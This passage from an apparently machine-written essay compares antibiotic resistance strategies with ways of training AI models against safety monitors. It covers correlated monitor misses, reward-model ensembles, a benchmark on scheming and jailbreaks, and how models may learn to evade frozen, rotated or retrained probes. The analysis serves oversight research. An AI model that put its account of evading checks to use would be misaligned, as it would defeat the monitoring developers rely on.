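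Even without such a defect, the simple product understates the risk. Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2011) modelled the growth of an infection inside one patient in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy*. They estimated that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients carry bacteria resistant to both main tuberculosis drugs, isoniazid and rifampicin, before treatment starts. Earlier estimates were about 1 in 10 million. The new estimate is higher mainly because the two mutations need not occur in the same division. A bacterium that becomes resistant to isoniazid early on can leave thousands of descendants, and any of them may acquire the second mutation. The immune system also kills bacteria throughout the infection, so the bacteria divide many more times than their final number suggests.

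These risks are still small. Colijn and colleagues estimate that double resistance emerges before or during properly delivered treatment in at most about 1 in 2,500 cases. Resistance to at least one drug is more common. According to *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance*, a clinical study by Gao and colleagues found that 62 of 1,671 infections (3.7%) initially susceptible to four drugs acquired some resistance during treatment. Missed doses, poor absorption and pockets of the lung that a drug barely reaches can leave bacteria exposed to only one drug at a time.

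### Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria

Doctors learned to combine tuberculosis drugs after watching a single drug fail. In the late 1940s, Britain's Medical Research Council compared streptomycin plus bed rest with bed rest alone. Crofton (2004), one of the trial's doctors, recalls the results in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. In the first six months, 4 of 55 patients on streptomycin died, compared with 15 of 52 on bed rest. In the next six months, 8 more died in the streptomycin group and 9 more in the bed rest group, so the gap in deaths barely widened. Many patients on streptomycin improved at first and then deteriorated as their bacteria became resistant.

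Bignall, Clegg and colleagues (1950) hoped that breaks in treatment would let resistant bacteria die out, so in a trial of 45 patients they gave some patients streptomycin only in alternate weeks or months. *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* reports that this did not delay resistance. Of 41 patients, 35 developed strains more than ten times as resistant as a reference strain, usually within two months.

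Adding a second drug made resistance much less common. The council tested streptomycin with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), a synthetic drug, and published the results in *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid* (1950). In *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017) write that streptomycin resistance appeared in 70% of cases after 120 days on streptomycin alone, but in at most 9% on the combination.

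The dose of the second drug mattered too. In a follow-up trial, 5 grams of PAS a day was enough for the treatment to work clinically, but 41% of patients on that dose had streptomycin-resistant bacteria after five months, compared with 7% of patients on 20 grams. A second drug can therefore help cure the patient and still be too weak to prevent resistance to the first.

Isoniazid, introduced soon afterwards, failed in the same way when doctors used it alone, with resistance in 70% of cases after three months. Combined with streptomycin and PAS, it formed what Kerantzas and Jacobs call the first curative regimen, with relapse rates as low as 4%. If one bacterium in 100,000 resists each drug, only one in 10¹⁵ resists all three, while a severe infection contains at most about 10¹⁰ bacteria. The third drug also helped the 1% to 3% of patients who caught strains that already resisted one of the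 drugs, because they still received two that worked. Crofton's team in Edinburgh combined drugs, made sure that patients took them, and eventually reported curing every case of pulmonary tuberculosis, which other doctors did not believe for several years.

HIV also has to acquire several separate mutations to survive a modern combination of drugs. Raymond describes a principle that HIV researchers call evolutionary distance, which is that even a single drug is harder to escape if the virus needs several independent mutations to resist it. Such a drug gives some of the protection of a combination.

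Combination treatments for malaria are under more strain from resistance. The standard treatment pairs an artemisinin drug, which kills most of the parasites quickly, with a partner drug that stays in the body longer and kills the rest. allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (2026) reports that a nationwide genetic survey found widespread markers of resistance in Ethiopia, including mutations associated with partial resistance to artemisinin. The findings raised concern about artemether-lumefantrine, the country's first-line combination. When artemisinin clears parasites more slowly, more are left for the partner drug to kill alone, which increases the chance of selecting for resistance to that drug too. Researchers have therefore been testing triple combinations, which add a second partner drug. As with the third tuberculosis drug, the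 reasoning is that a parasite partly resistant to artemisinin would still face two others.

### What trials of antibiotic combinations found

For bacterial infections in general, the evidence is much less clear. In *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024) found 42 trials that compared more antibiotics with fewer and tested for resistance before and after treatment. They could pool 29 of these, with 5,054 patients. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that patients on more antibiotics acquired resistant bacteria more often than patients on fewer.

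| Trials | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 1.23 | 0.68 to 2.25 |
| No antibiotic in common between the groups | 4.73 | 2.14 to 10.42 |
| At least one antibiotic in common | 0.55 | 0.28 to 1.07 |
| Counting only resistance to antibiotics that both groups took | 0.39 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.55 |
| *Mycobacterium avium* complex, relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.52 |
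| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 3.42 | 1.03 to 11.43 |

The overall result is compatible with substantial benefit or substantial harm. One reason is that only nine trials defined resistance as an outcome, and most had too few patients to detect even a large effect. Thirteen trials dropped out of the pooled analysis because nobody in either group acquired resistance. These included the only two eligible tuberculosis trials, so tuberculosis treatment, the best-known success of combination therapy, contributed nothing to the average.

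Many trials also compared different drugs instead of testing one drug with and without a partner. If one group takes drug A and the other takes B and C, the result depends on how good each drug is and how much resistance to it already exists. The double-mutant argument implies only that adding B protects A against resistance. The closest tests of this are trials in which both groups took the same drug and researchers counted resistance only to that drug. In those trials, the odds of resistance were about 60% lower with the combination. This is encouraging, but it comes from one of many subgroup analyses, and results varied widely between trials.

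Biology may also explain part of the uncertainty. In many bacteria, one molecular pump can expel several antibiotics, and one plasmid can carry resistance to several. The trials also counted resistant bacteria that patients might have picked up elsewhere or carried undetected from the start. A strain that already resists every drug in a combination gains a larger advantage than it would from a single drug, and the combination exposes more of the harmless gut bacteria to selection.

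Reviewers disagree about some species, including *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Raymond cites encouraging results from combinations against it, while Siedentop and colleagues found more resistance with more antibiotics. Their confidence interval for that species runs from almost no effect to an elevenfold increase in the odds of resistance, so the finding is weak support for a rule against combinations. The evidence for combinations is strongest where resistance comes from new mutations and doctors can choose drugs with separate targets.

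### When two checks miss the same thing

For AI checks, the counterpart of a double mutant is an instance of misbehaviour that gets past two checks, A and B. Its probability is

P(miss both) = P(miss A) × P(miss B given A missed)

Suppose two checks, A and B, each miss 10% of cheating. Of 1,000 instances of cheating, A misses 100. If B's errors are independent of A's, B misses 10 of those 100, and the joint miss rate is 1%. If B misses 60 of the 100, the joint rate is 6%, and B has caught fewer than half of the instances A missed. If B misses all 100, adding it achieves nothing. B's miss rate is 10% in every case, so a developer cannot tell these situations apart by testing each check separately.

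Correlation matters more as the checks improve. If each of two checks misses a share p of cheats and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10% and a modest correlation of 0.2, the joint rate is 2.8%, about three times the rate for independent checks. With p at 1% and the same correlation, it is 0.21%, about 21 times the rate for independent checks. A developer who multiplies two low miss rates together may therefore greatly underestimate how many cheats get past both checks.

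Some correlation between checks is likely because they may start from the same language model or learn from the same examples. Some misbehaviour is also harder for any check to recognise, just as a faster mutation rate makes resistance to every drug more likely.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, independently of each other, and the developer acts whenever either one flags an answer, almost 2% of honest answers will be wrongly flagged. During training, each false alarm penalises an honest answer. False alarms are comparable to side effects in medicine. Siedentop and colleagues found that patients on more antibiotics had higher odds of having their treatment changed because of adverse events (odds ratio 1.61). A fair test of combined checks therefore has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed.

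### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first studied combined scores of this kind in reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer and supply the reward for training. A model trained long enough against one reward model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, and the developer must decide how to combine the scores.

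Suppose three reward models give one answer 9, 9 and 3 points, and each gives another answer 6. Averaging ranks the first answer higher, 7 to 6. Worst-case scoring, which counts only the lowest score, ranks the second higher, 6 to 3. Worst-case scoring is right if the first answer exploited flaws in two of the models, while averaging is right if that answer was good and the third model misjudged it. Worst-case scoring is closer to a drug combination because an answer needs a high score from every model to earn a high reward. But one badly calibrated model can then keep good answers from earning a high reward.

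In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested worst-case scoring in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. Worst-case scoring nearly eliminated overrated answers when the ensemble was used only to pick the best of several sampled answers. In reinforcement learning it reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?* Their ensembles also did better than single reward models, especially when each member had gone through its own pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

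Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained five guard models, classifiers that label a conversation as safe or unsafe, and applied the worst-case rule by giving each conversation the highest unsafe score from any of the five. Across seven kinds of unfamiliar misbehaviour, the ensemble caught 29.5% on average, slightly less than the 31.3% that a single guard caught at the same false-alarm rate. The five guards' outputs were so highly correlated that using them together was much like using one.

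### Joining a guard model to an anomaly detector

Feng and colleagues had more success with checks that test for different things. A guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, while an anomaly detector measures how much it differs from the training data. The detector might therefore flag a new kind of misbehaviour that the guard rates as safe.

Researchers built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test how well checks catch unfamiliar failures. The training data for commercial guard models already includes examples of most known failures, so the researchers trained their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds. They set each check's threshold to flag only 1% of familiar, safe conversations, then measured the share of each unfamiliar kind of failure that it caught.

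The researchers added two detectors to the guard. One measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance, or how far the guard's internal activations lie from their usual range on safe conversations, allowing for how much they normally vary. The combined score is the guard's score plus a weight times the detectors' score. The researchers used the largest weight that did not make the guard worse at catching familiar failures, and did not tune it on unfamiliar ones.

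| Unfamiliar failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
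| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The same guard caught 90.8% of familiar failures, so it was weak here mostly because the test was unfamiliar. The detectors helped considerably with some failures but hardly at all with deception about tools or insecure code. Adding them lowered the average miss rate from 68.7% to 60.8%. They caught about a ninth of what the guard had missed, far less than would be expected from two good checks with independent errors.

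The gain from combining checks still compares well with the alternatives. In one model family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard about 20 times larger. Training the guard on a wider range of failures improved its performance on some new ones, such as scheming, but had little effect on most.

False alarms were the main drawback. The guard alone flagged none of the harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from its training data, but the version with both detectors flagged 97.8% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut the false-alarm rate for the guard with that detector from 98.4% to 7.6%. Developers can apparently correct such errors with little data once they know about them, but they first have to find each kind of harmless, unfamiliar input that causes them.

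### Whether wider coverage lasts through training

MOOD measures coverage of a fixed set of failures. No model in the experiment received a reward for getting past the guard or the detectors. Once the reward includes a combined check, training shifts the mix of misbehaviour towards cases that both checks miss.

Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example, whose monitor missed a tenth of the cheats, adds a second check and applies the same penalty whenever either check flags an answer. The table shows how much this might help, giving unflagged cheating as a share of all answers.

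| Second check | At the start | After 5 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 56% | 94% |
| Misses 60% of what the first missed | 3% | 43% | 91% |
| Misses 10% of what the first missed | 0.5% | 11% | 62% |

Unflagged cheats earn 1 point on average and honest answers 0.6, so the ratio of unflagged cheats to honest answers grows by a factor of about 1.7 at every update. The second check changes only the cheats' starting share. Without it, unflagged cheats overtake honest answers after four or five updates. A correlated second check delays this by about one update, and an independent one roughly doubles the delay. That could be enough if training is short, but the model still shifts toward unflagged cheats.

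Combination therapy for tuberculosis does better because the expected number of bacteria resistant to both drugs at the start is far below one. For checks to offer the same protection, answers that get past all of them must be so rare that training probably never samples one. Suppose a run samples 100,000 answers. If one answer in ten million gets past both checks, the chance that the run includes any is about 1%. At the 0.5% rate in the table, it would include about 500 from the outset. A miss rate of a few per cent would be excellent for a monitor, but it is very high compared with bacterial mutation rates. Even a very low joint miss rate would protect the model only if training could not teach it to get past one check and then the other, as bacteria can become resistant to one drug and then another.

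Some evidence suggests that combined checks can keep working when models are trained against them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in October 2025 that models trained against an output monitor and a reasoning monitor together did not learn to reason about harmful tasks undetected. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* offers a possible explanation: misbehaviour that gets past several different checks may exist but be so unlike the model's usual answers that training has difficulty reaching it, which would make honest behaviour easier to learn. The post presents this as hypothetical, and nobody has measured how hard such behaviour is to reach in a frontier model.

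The post also discusses a comment by Josh Levy on the OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues deliberately let the monitor see the chain of thought but not the model's actions, so that they could study the effect of pressure on the chain of thought alone. Levy argues that this made concealment the easiest way to earn the reward, and that a monitor with access to both might have made it easier to solve the problem honestly. If so, the experiment is better evidence against training on one partial check than against training on checks in general.

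Adding checks to the reward also leaves fewer for evaluation. If a developer's four checks are all classifiers trained on the same data, a model that learns to get past two of them will probably get past the others too, so the developer has neither a strong combination nor an independent test.

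## The case for rotating checks

A developer with several safety checks could train a model against one for a while, then switch to another before the model has adapted far to the first, rather than applying every check to every answer. Hospitals have tried rotating antibiotics in this way, and researchers have compared rotation with other strategies in mathematical models, hospital wards and laboratory experiments. None of this research is about AI, so the comparison with safety checks is an inference.

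### The crop-rotation idea

Farmers rotate crops partly to starve the pests of one crop while another grows. By the 1980s, clinicians were asking whether hospitals could do the same with antibiotics, according to *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing* (Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues, 2017). In cycling, a hospital favours one drug for weeks or months, then restricts it and favours another, and later returns to the first.

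Antibiotic cycling works only if resistance to a drug is enough of a disadvantage to bacteria that it fades while the drug is withdrawn, and if it does not return as soon as the drug does. According to Beardmore and colleagues, cycling fails if either condition is unmet. The second drug must also kill bacteria that resist the first, so cross-resistance would defeat the purpose. Collateral sensitivity, in which resistance to the first drug makes bacteria more vulnerable to the second, would help.

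Rotation is usually compared with mixing, which means giving different patients different drugs. Hospitals often do something close to mixing without planning to. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who modelled both policies, pointed out in a University of Washington article (2004) that doctors have their own favourite drugs, which produces much the same variety.

### Why the early models favoured mixing

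Bonhoeffer, Lipsitch and Levin published the first influential model in 1997. It follows four groups of people: u are uninfected, w carry a strain that both drugs kill, a carry a strain that resists drug A, and b carry a strain that resists drug B. A fraction fA of treated patients get drug A and the rest, fB, get drug B. In slightly simplified notation, with a prime for the rate of change, the infected groups follow

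w′ = (βu − c − r − h) w

a′ = (βu − c − r − k − h·fB) a + h·s·fA·w

b′ = (βu − c − r − k − h·fA) b + h·s·fB·w

Each infected patient infects others at a rate βu, dies at a rate c and recovers unaided at a rate r. An effective drug adds h to the recovery rate. Resistance puts a strain at a disadvantage, k, because patients clear resistant strains slightly faster. The last term in the second and third equations covers the share s of treated patients whose infection becomes resistant during treatment.

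Only drug B holds back the strain that resists A, through the term h·fB. Under mixing, fB is always one half, while under cycling it alternates between 0 and 1. The average is one half either way, so it isn't obvious why the two policies should differ.

Rotation and mixing differ because infections multiply. Suppose a ward has 16 patients with a strain resistant to drug A and 16 with a strain resistant to drug B. When everyone gets drug A, A-resistant infections double every month and B-resistant infections halve. When everyone gets drug B, the reverse happens. Under mixing, both stay at 16. These figures are invented, and they leave out new resistance and the limited number of people to infect.

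| Month | Mixing | Switching every month | Switching every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 68 |
| 3 | 32 | 40 | 130 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 68 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

All three policies end where they began, but at the worst point of the three-month cycle, 128 of the 130 infected patients carry a strain that resists the drug in use. This is Blanquart's intuition for the early results. When cycling is slow, the strain that resists the current drug takes over and most prescriptions stop working.

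In *Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance* (2004), Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch reached a similar conclusion with a model of a hospital. They explained that although cycling varies a hospital's prescriptions over a year, a strain that spreads from one patient to the next usually encounters the same drug again, unless it spreads around a switching date. Under mixing, two patients who share a room may be on different drugs, so the strain encounters a new one much more often. Bergstrom and colleagues predicted that cycling was unlikely to slow resistance and might even make it harder to control.

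### The intensive-care trial

The best clinical test took place in eight intensive care units in Belgium, France, Germany, Portugal and Slovenia. *Antibiotic rotation strategies to reduce antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacteria* (van Duijn and Bonten, 2014) sets out the plan. Gram-negative bacteria are a large group that includes *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Pseudomonas*. The trial varied the drug that doctors gave first, before the laboratory had identified the infection.

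Each unit began with four months of its usual care. It then followed one policy for nine months, returned to usual care for one month and followed the other policy for nine months. A random draw decided which came first. During cycling, the preferred class of antibiotic changed every six weeks, so each unit went through its three classes twice. During mixing, the preferred class changed with every new course of treatment. Doctors could depart from the plan whenever a patient's safety required it.

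Once a month, staff swabbed the throat and perineum of every patient in the unit, and a central laboratory tested the swabs for resistant bacteria. The planners expected about 2,160 samples. They calculated that 1,842 would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point change in the share of patients carrying resistant bacteria.

*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results. Cycling and mixing had similar effects, with no statistically significant difference in how common resistant bacteria were.

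Averages for a whole unit can hide what happens to individual patients, so the team later analysed the records of 1,613 admissions to seven of the units (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2022, *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on acquisition*). All of these patients had initially tested negative for resistant bacteria. During cycling, 62 of 855 (7.3%) acquired them, compared with 39 of 758 (5.1%) during mixing. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). After adjustment for age, length of stay and other factors, the odds of acquisition were 38% lower under mixing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 62% lower to no difference.

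van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the policies do not differ. The figures are also compatible with a real advantage for mixing, although staff took fewer samples during the mixing periods and may have missed some cases. A smaller study leans slightly the other way. Cobos-Trigueros, Solé and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, followed 969 patients in one Barcelona unit that alternated between the policies. Leaving out an outbreak from an outside source, 19.3% of patients acquired resistant or potentially resistant bacteria during mixing and 15.4% during cycling, which was again within the range of chance. Death rates were almost identical.

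The European trial had two limits that matter for the crop-rotation idea. All three classes of antibiotic were beta-lactams, relatives of penicillin, and some bacteria resist more than one of them. Van Duijn and Bonten accepted that drugs with different mechanisms might show a larger effect, but resistance had already left few other choices in many European units. The trial also had no group that stayed on usual care throughout, so it cannot show whether either of the two kinds of rotation it compared is better than none. *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization*, a meta-analysis of intensive care studies, found less resistance under both policies than in earlier periods without either, but other infection-control measures may explain part of the improvement.

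*Effects of Antibiotic Cycling Policy on Incidence of Healthcare-Associated MRSA* describes a hospital-wide cycling schedule based on a statistical analysis of the hospital's own past data. MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, became more frequent during cycling, and the increase reversed when the hospital returned to its standard policy. The German guideline *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital* advises against scheduled cycling as a way to reverse serious resistance, but reports some evidence for balanced use of several drugs.

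### Why neither policy wins in general

Beardmore and colleagues argue that the trials were inconclusive for a mathematical reason. In their simplest example, doctors know from past cases that the bacteria resist drug A in 90% of patients and drug B in 10%, but cannot tell in advance which drug a given patient's bacteria resist. If half the patients get each drug, 50% receive one that works, compared with 90% if everyone gets B. An even mix is a poor choice whenever doctors know that one drug is currently better.

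The better drug changes as bacteria adapt. The best policy in this example is to give every patient whichever drug currently meets less resistance, and to switch when that changes. Beardmore and colleagues call this reactive cycling. The worst policy also cycles the drugs, but doctors always switch to the one that meets more resistance. Every mixing policy performs somewhere between these two.

The same pattern appears in their more detailed models, including versions of the 1997 and 2004 ones. Switching very quickly between two drugs has nearly the same effect as giving each to half the patients. The table above suggests this, since monthly switching gives an average of 36 infected patients, close to the 32 under mixing, while switching every three months gives 63. So for any mixing policy, some cycling schedule does about as well, and others do worse. A trial that compares one schedule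 with one mix could therefore favour either strategy. A hospital also cannot change its standard drug every day, so the schedules closest to mixing may be impractical.

Beardmore and colleagues think earlier modellers favoured mixing partly because they gave both drugs identical properties. That is the special case in which a 50:50 mix does best, although it seems like a fair comparison.

This did not settle the argument about reactive cycling. Beardmore and Peña-Miller first proposed it in 2010, and Bonhoeffer and two colleagues replied that year with simulations in which mixing still did better. *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards* models a related policy, in which doctors choose a new patient's drug using recent resistance data from the ward. This policy beats mixing only when the simulation includes the chance fluctuations of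 a small ward. In the model in *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals*, strict cycling did harm, but cycling worked in most settings when doctors could adjust individual patients' treatment.

Fixed schedules ignore evidence about which checks still work. If a developer's hidden tests show that one monitor now misses 90% of the remaining cheats and another misses 10%, the developer has good reason to switch to the second before the scheduled date. However, switching in response to test results requires those hidden tests, and once their results determine which check the model trains against, the tests have some influence on training.

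### Combination, mixing and cycling compared

*Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited* (Uecker and Bonhoeffer, 2021) reviewed 18 modelling studies. Combination usually ranks first and mixing second, with cycling equal to mixing or slightly worse, but no policy is always best.

Much of the disagreement comes from modellers measuring different outcomes. In Uecker and Bonhoeffer's model, combination is best for keeping as many patients as possible uninfected in the first year, followed by mixing and then cycling. The order reverses if the aim is to delay the moment when 10% of patients carry a strain that resists both drugs. When everyone takes both drugs, a doubly resistant strain has few competitors. Under cycling, strains that resist one drug survive and compete with it.

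Uecker and Bonhoeffer prefer to judge a policy mainly by whether patients recover, since a hospital could avoid resistance by treating no one. Jamieson-Lane, Friedrich and Blasius (2022), in *Comparing optimization criteria in antibiotic allocation protocols*, find that policies chosen only to delay multiple resistance often leave patients worse off in the short and long run. They consider combining antibiotics appropriate in a wide range of settings.

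In *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*, Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021) tested the policies on real bacteria. For each policy, a robot ran four copies of a miniature hospital on a shared plastic plate. Each copy had 94 small wells that stood for patients, and each well held either clean growth medium or *E. coli*. Every day the robot moved bacteria to fresh plates, added the drugs, replaced some wells to imitate discharge and admission, and carried a little liquid between wells to imitate infection. The strain mutated about 100 times as fast as normal, so that resistance would appear within the experiment. The two drugs, streptomycin and nalidixic acid, work in different ways.

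In the first scenario, new arrivals carried either no bacteria or bacteria that both drugs could kill. Over 40 days the combination cleared the infected wells completely. Cycling and mixing gave similar results, worse than the combination but better than either drug alone. The combination also did best when some new arrivals carried bacteria already resistant to one of the drugs.

The combination lost its advantage when some arrivals resisted both drugs, and all the policies then ended with high levels of double resistance. The dose didn't explain the combination's earlier success, because the combination still prevented double resistance when the concentration of each drug was halved.

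Angst and colleagues expected some double resistance to evolve in the first scenario, but none spread. They suggest that the particular mutations may have interfered with one another, so another pair of drugs might do worse. Because the experiment used plastic wells, it also left out side effects and the gut bacteria that a real course of antibiotics exposes to the drugs.

### Four ways to use a check during training

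An AI developer has more choices than a hospital. The developer can fit a probe once and train the model against it (a frozen probe), or refit the probe during training on fresh examples from the current model (a retrained probe). They can also alternate between two or more fixed checks (a scheduled swap), as in cycling, or choose one at random for each sampled answer, as in mixing. The same options exist for monitors.

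We can compare several of these using the earlier invented example, in which half the answers start as cheats. Suppose the developer has two checks that each miss 10% of the cheats, and their errors are independent. Cheats that both checks miss then make up 0.5% of all answers. The table shows total cheating as a share of all answers.

| Policy | After 5 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|
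| The same frozen check throughout | 56% | 94% |
| Swap after five updates | 56% | 62% |
| Swap after every update | 16% | 62% |
| One check at random for each answer | 24% | 65% |
| Both checks on every answer | 12% | 62% |

After five updates, the ranking broadly matches the one in medicine. Using both checks does best, followed by rapid swapping and then random choice, while slow swapping has not helped yet. Rapid swapping beats random choice here only because the invented updates are so large. With small updates, the two would perform almost the same, just as fast cycling resembles mixing in the hospital models.

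By the tenth update, every policy that uses both checks gives nearly the same result. Cheats that only one check misses have mostly disappeared, or at least stopped growing. Cheats that both checks miss keep multiplying, because they earn the full reward whatever order the developer applies the checks in. Something similar happened in the robot hospitals when doubly resistant bacteria arrived from outside. Rotating a fixed set of checks can therefore postpone evasion, but it cannot catch cheats that every check in the set misses.

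Slow swapping looks better for training than for hospitals in one respect, because a developer mostly cares about the finished model, while a hospital has to count everyone who falls ill during a bad spell. The schedule that swaps after five updates matches the other schedules by the tenth update. But a developer who stopped training just before the swap would release a model that cheats on more than half its answers.

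Developers can also use an idle check to measure the model without training against it, a use that an unused antibiotic doesn't have. After five updates against the first check alone, that check flags under 1% of the remaining cheats, while the second check, not yet used in training, flags about 90%. A developer who ran the second check only as a measurement would see that the model was still cheating before switching checks. Training against both checks from the start gives up this warning, and rotation loses it once training against the second check begins.

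Another reason to rotate is that using one check per answer takes about half as much computing as running both. It also avoids the extra false alarms that come from penalising every answer that either check flags. Choosing the check at random also helps against human attackers, because they cannot know which one they will face.

### Retraining the check

Refitting a probe is closer to inventing a new drug than to rotating old ones. New antibiotics are rare, and Jamieson-Lane and colleagues count only a few truly novel compounds in the past 30 years. But a simple probe takes little compute to refit, so a developer could do it many times in one training run.

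Refitting a check keeps up with the model only if it happens often enough. In the invented example with a single check, unflagged cheats grow about tenfold relative to honest answers every four and a half updates. Suppose each refit lets the check catch nine-tenths of the cheats it had been missing, while still catching the old ones. If the developer refits it after every second update, only about 0.3% of answers are cheats by the tenth update. If they refit it just once, after the fifth update, 62% are cheats by the tenth. In the long run, unflagged cheating shrinks if refits come more often than every four and a half updates and grows if they come less often.

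Rotating checks by refitting a probe assumes that the developer can find the cheats the old probe missed. The probe's own classifications contain no information about those cheats, so someone has to supply better labels, such as from hidden tests or careful human review. Those labels then become part of the training process, so the developer needs a separate way to evaluate the finished model.

Developers can treat reward models the same way. After a round of training, they collect new human ratings of the current model's answers, refit the reward model and begin another round. The new ratings can expose answers that the old reward model overrated, but not those that also mislead the human raters.

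The assumption that every refit works equally well is also optimistic. Nanda worries that constant retraining may leave nothing readable. A model trained against a probe that keeps adapting can lower the probe's score by giving up the bad behaviour, but the training may instead change the activations until no probe of that kind can detect the behaviour. Refitting would then fail, and so would every similar probe the developer has kept in reserve.

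A frozen probe, by contrast, may fail sooner because the model has to learn to evade only one fixed pattern. But the information may remain elsewhere in the activations, where a new probe could find it. Retraining the probe therefore offers better protection while it works but may do more damage if it fails. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether training produces honest behaviour or an unreadable representation more easily. A developer could investigate this by fitting new probes after runs with frozen and retrained probes.

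### A simulation of changing tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, looks at changing checks on a larger scale. The simulation has a population of abstract "models", which are not language models, and each holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which is the good or harm it would do in the world, and an alignment signal, which is how well it scores on a test. A belief is deceptive if it would do harm but scores well.

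Each model takes the test, and its score sets its chance of being a parent of the next generation. Eicher compares this to developers building new systems from the data, designs and weights of successful ones. Selection therefore acts on whole models over generations, rather than on one model's individual answers as reinforcement learning does.

The outcome depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between a belief's test signal and its true value. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

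1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% when the test tells the evaluator nothing (ρ = 0), about 17% when ρ is 0.5 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Selection can then make matters worse. In a later version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, a deceptive cluster that began as 10% of the pool led to a final deceptive share of about 32%.

The most complex version compares a fixed test with several ways of improving it. In "dynamic testing", the evaluator drops weak or redundant questions and adds new ones that target, for example, deceptive beliefs common among successful models. This is closer to retraining a check than to rotating a fixed set of checks. In other runs, the evaluator gets better over time at telling good beliefs from harmful ones, which raises ρ. Offspring sometimes swap one belief for another through mutation.

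| Change from the fixed test | True value | Deceptive share | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic testing alone | −0.060 | not given | no clear change |
| Better evaluator alone | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 | −0.101 |
| Both, with mutation | +0.122 | −0.087 | no clear change |

Changing the questions alone made the population slightly worse. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may disrupt the population until it adapts. The better evaluator reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which Eicher regards as a commercial cost. Doing both, with mutation, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value without a clear loss in test scores.

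The last row changes three things at once, and Eicher did not test them in pairs. The better evaluator and mutation might produce most of the gain without any new questions. The units are also arbitrary, so a fall of 0.060 in true value can't be translated into the behaviour of a real system. The simulation does show that, under its assumptions, a changing test isn't necessarily better than a fixed one, because new questions can fail to help when the evaluator is no better at recognising harm.

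## The case for strong checks and heavy penalties

In Eicher's simulation, a better evaluator reduced deception, but new questions alone did not. A developer could take this as a reason to build one very accurate check and heavily penalise whatever it flags. The nearest medical counterpart is a high dose, which doctors have long regarded as protection against resistance, though some evolutionary biologists now dispute this. The comparison is an inference, since neither these biologists nor the AI researchers who train models against checks make it.

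### Why doctors hit hard

Paul Ehrlich, the German physician who developed the first effective drug for syphilis, advised doctors in 1913 to hit infections hard and early. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave similar advice in his 1945 Nobel lecture: "if you use penicillin, use enough". *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) gives the two usual reasons for this advice. A high dose kills susceptible microbes quickly, so fewer resistant mutants arise during treatment. It can also kill partly resistant microbes before they can acquire further mutations and become fully resistant.

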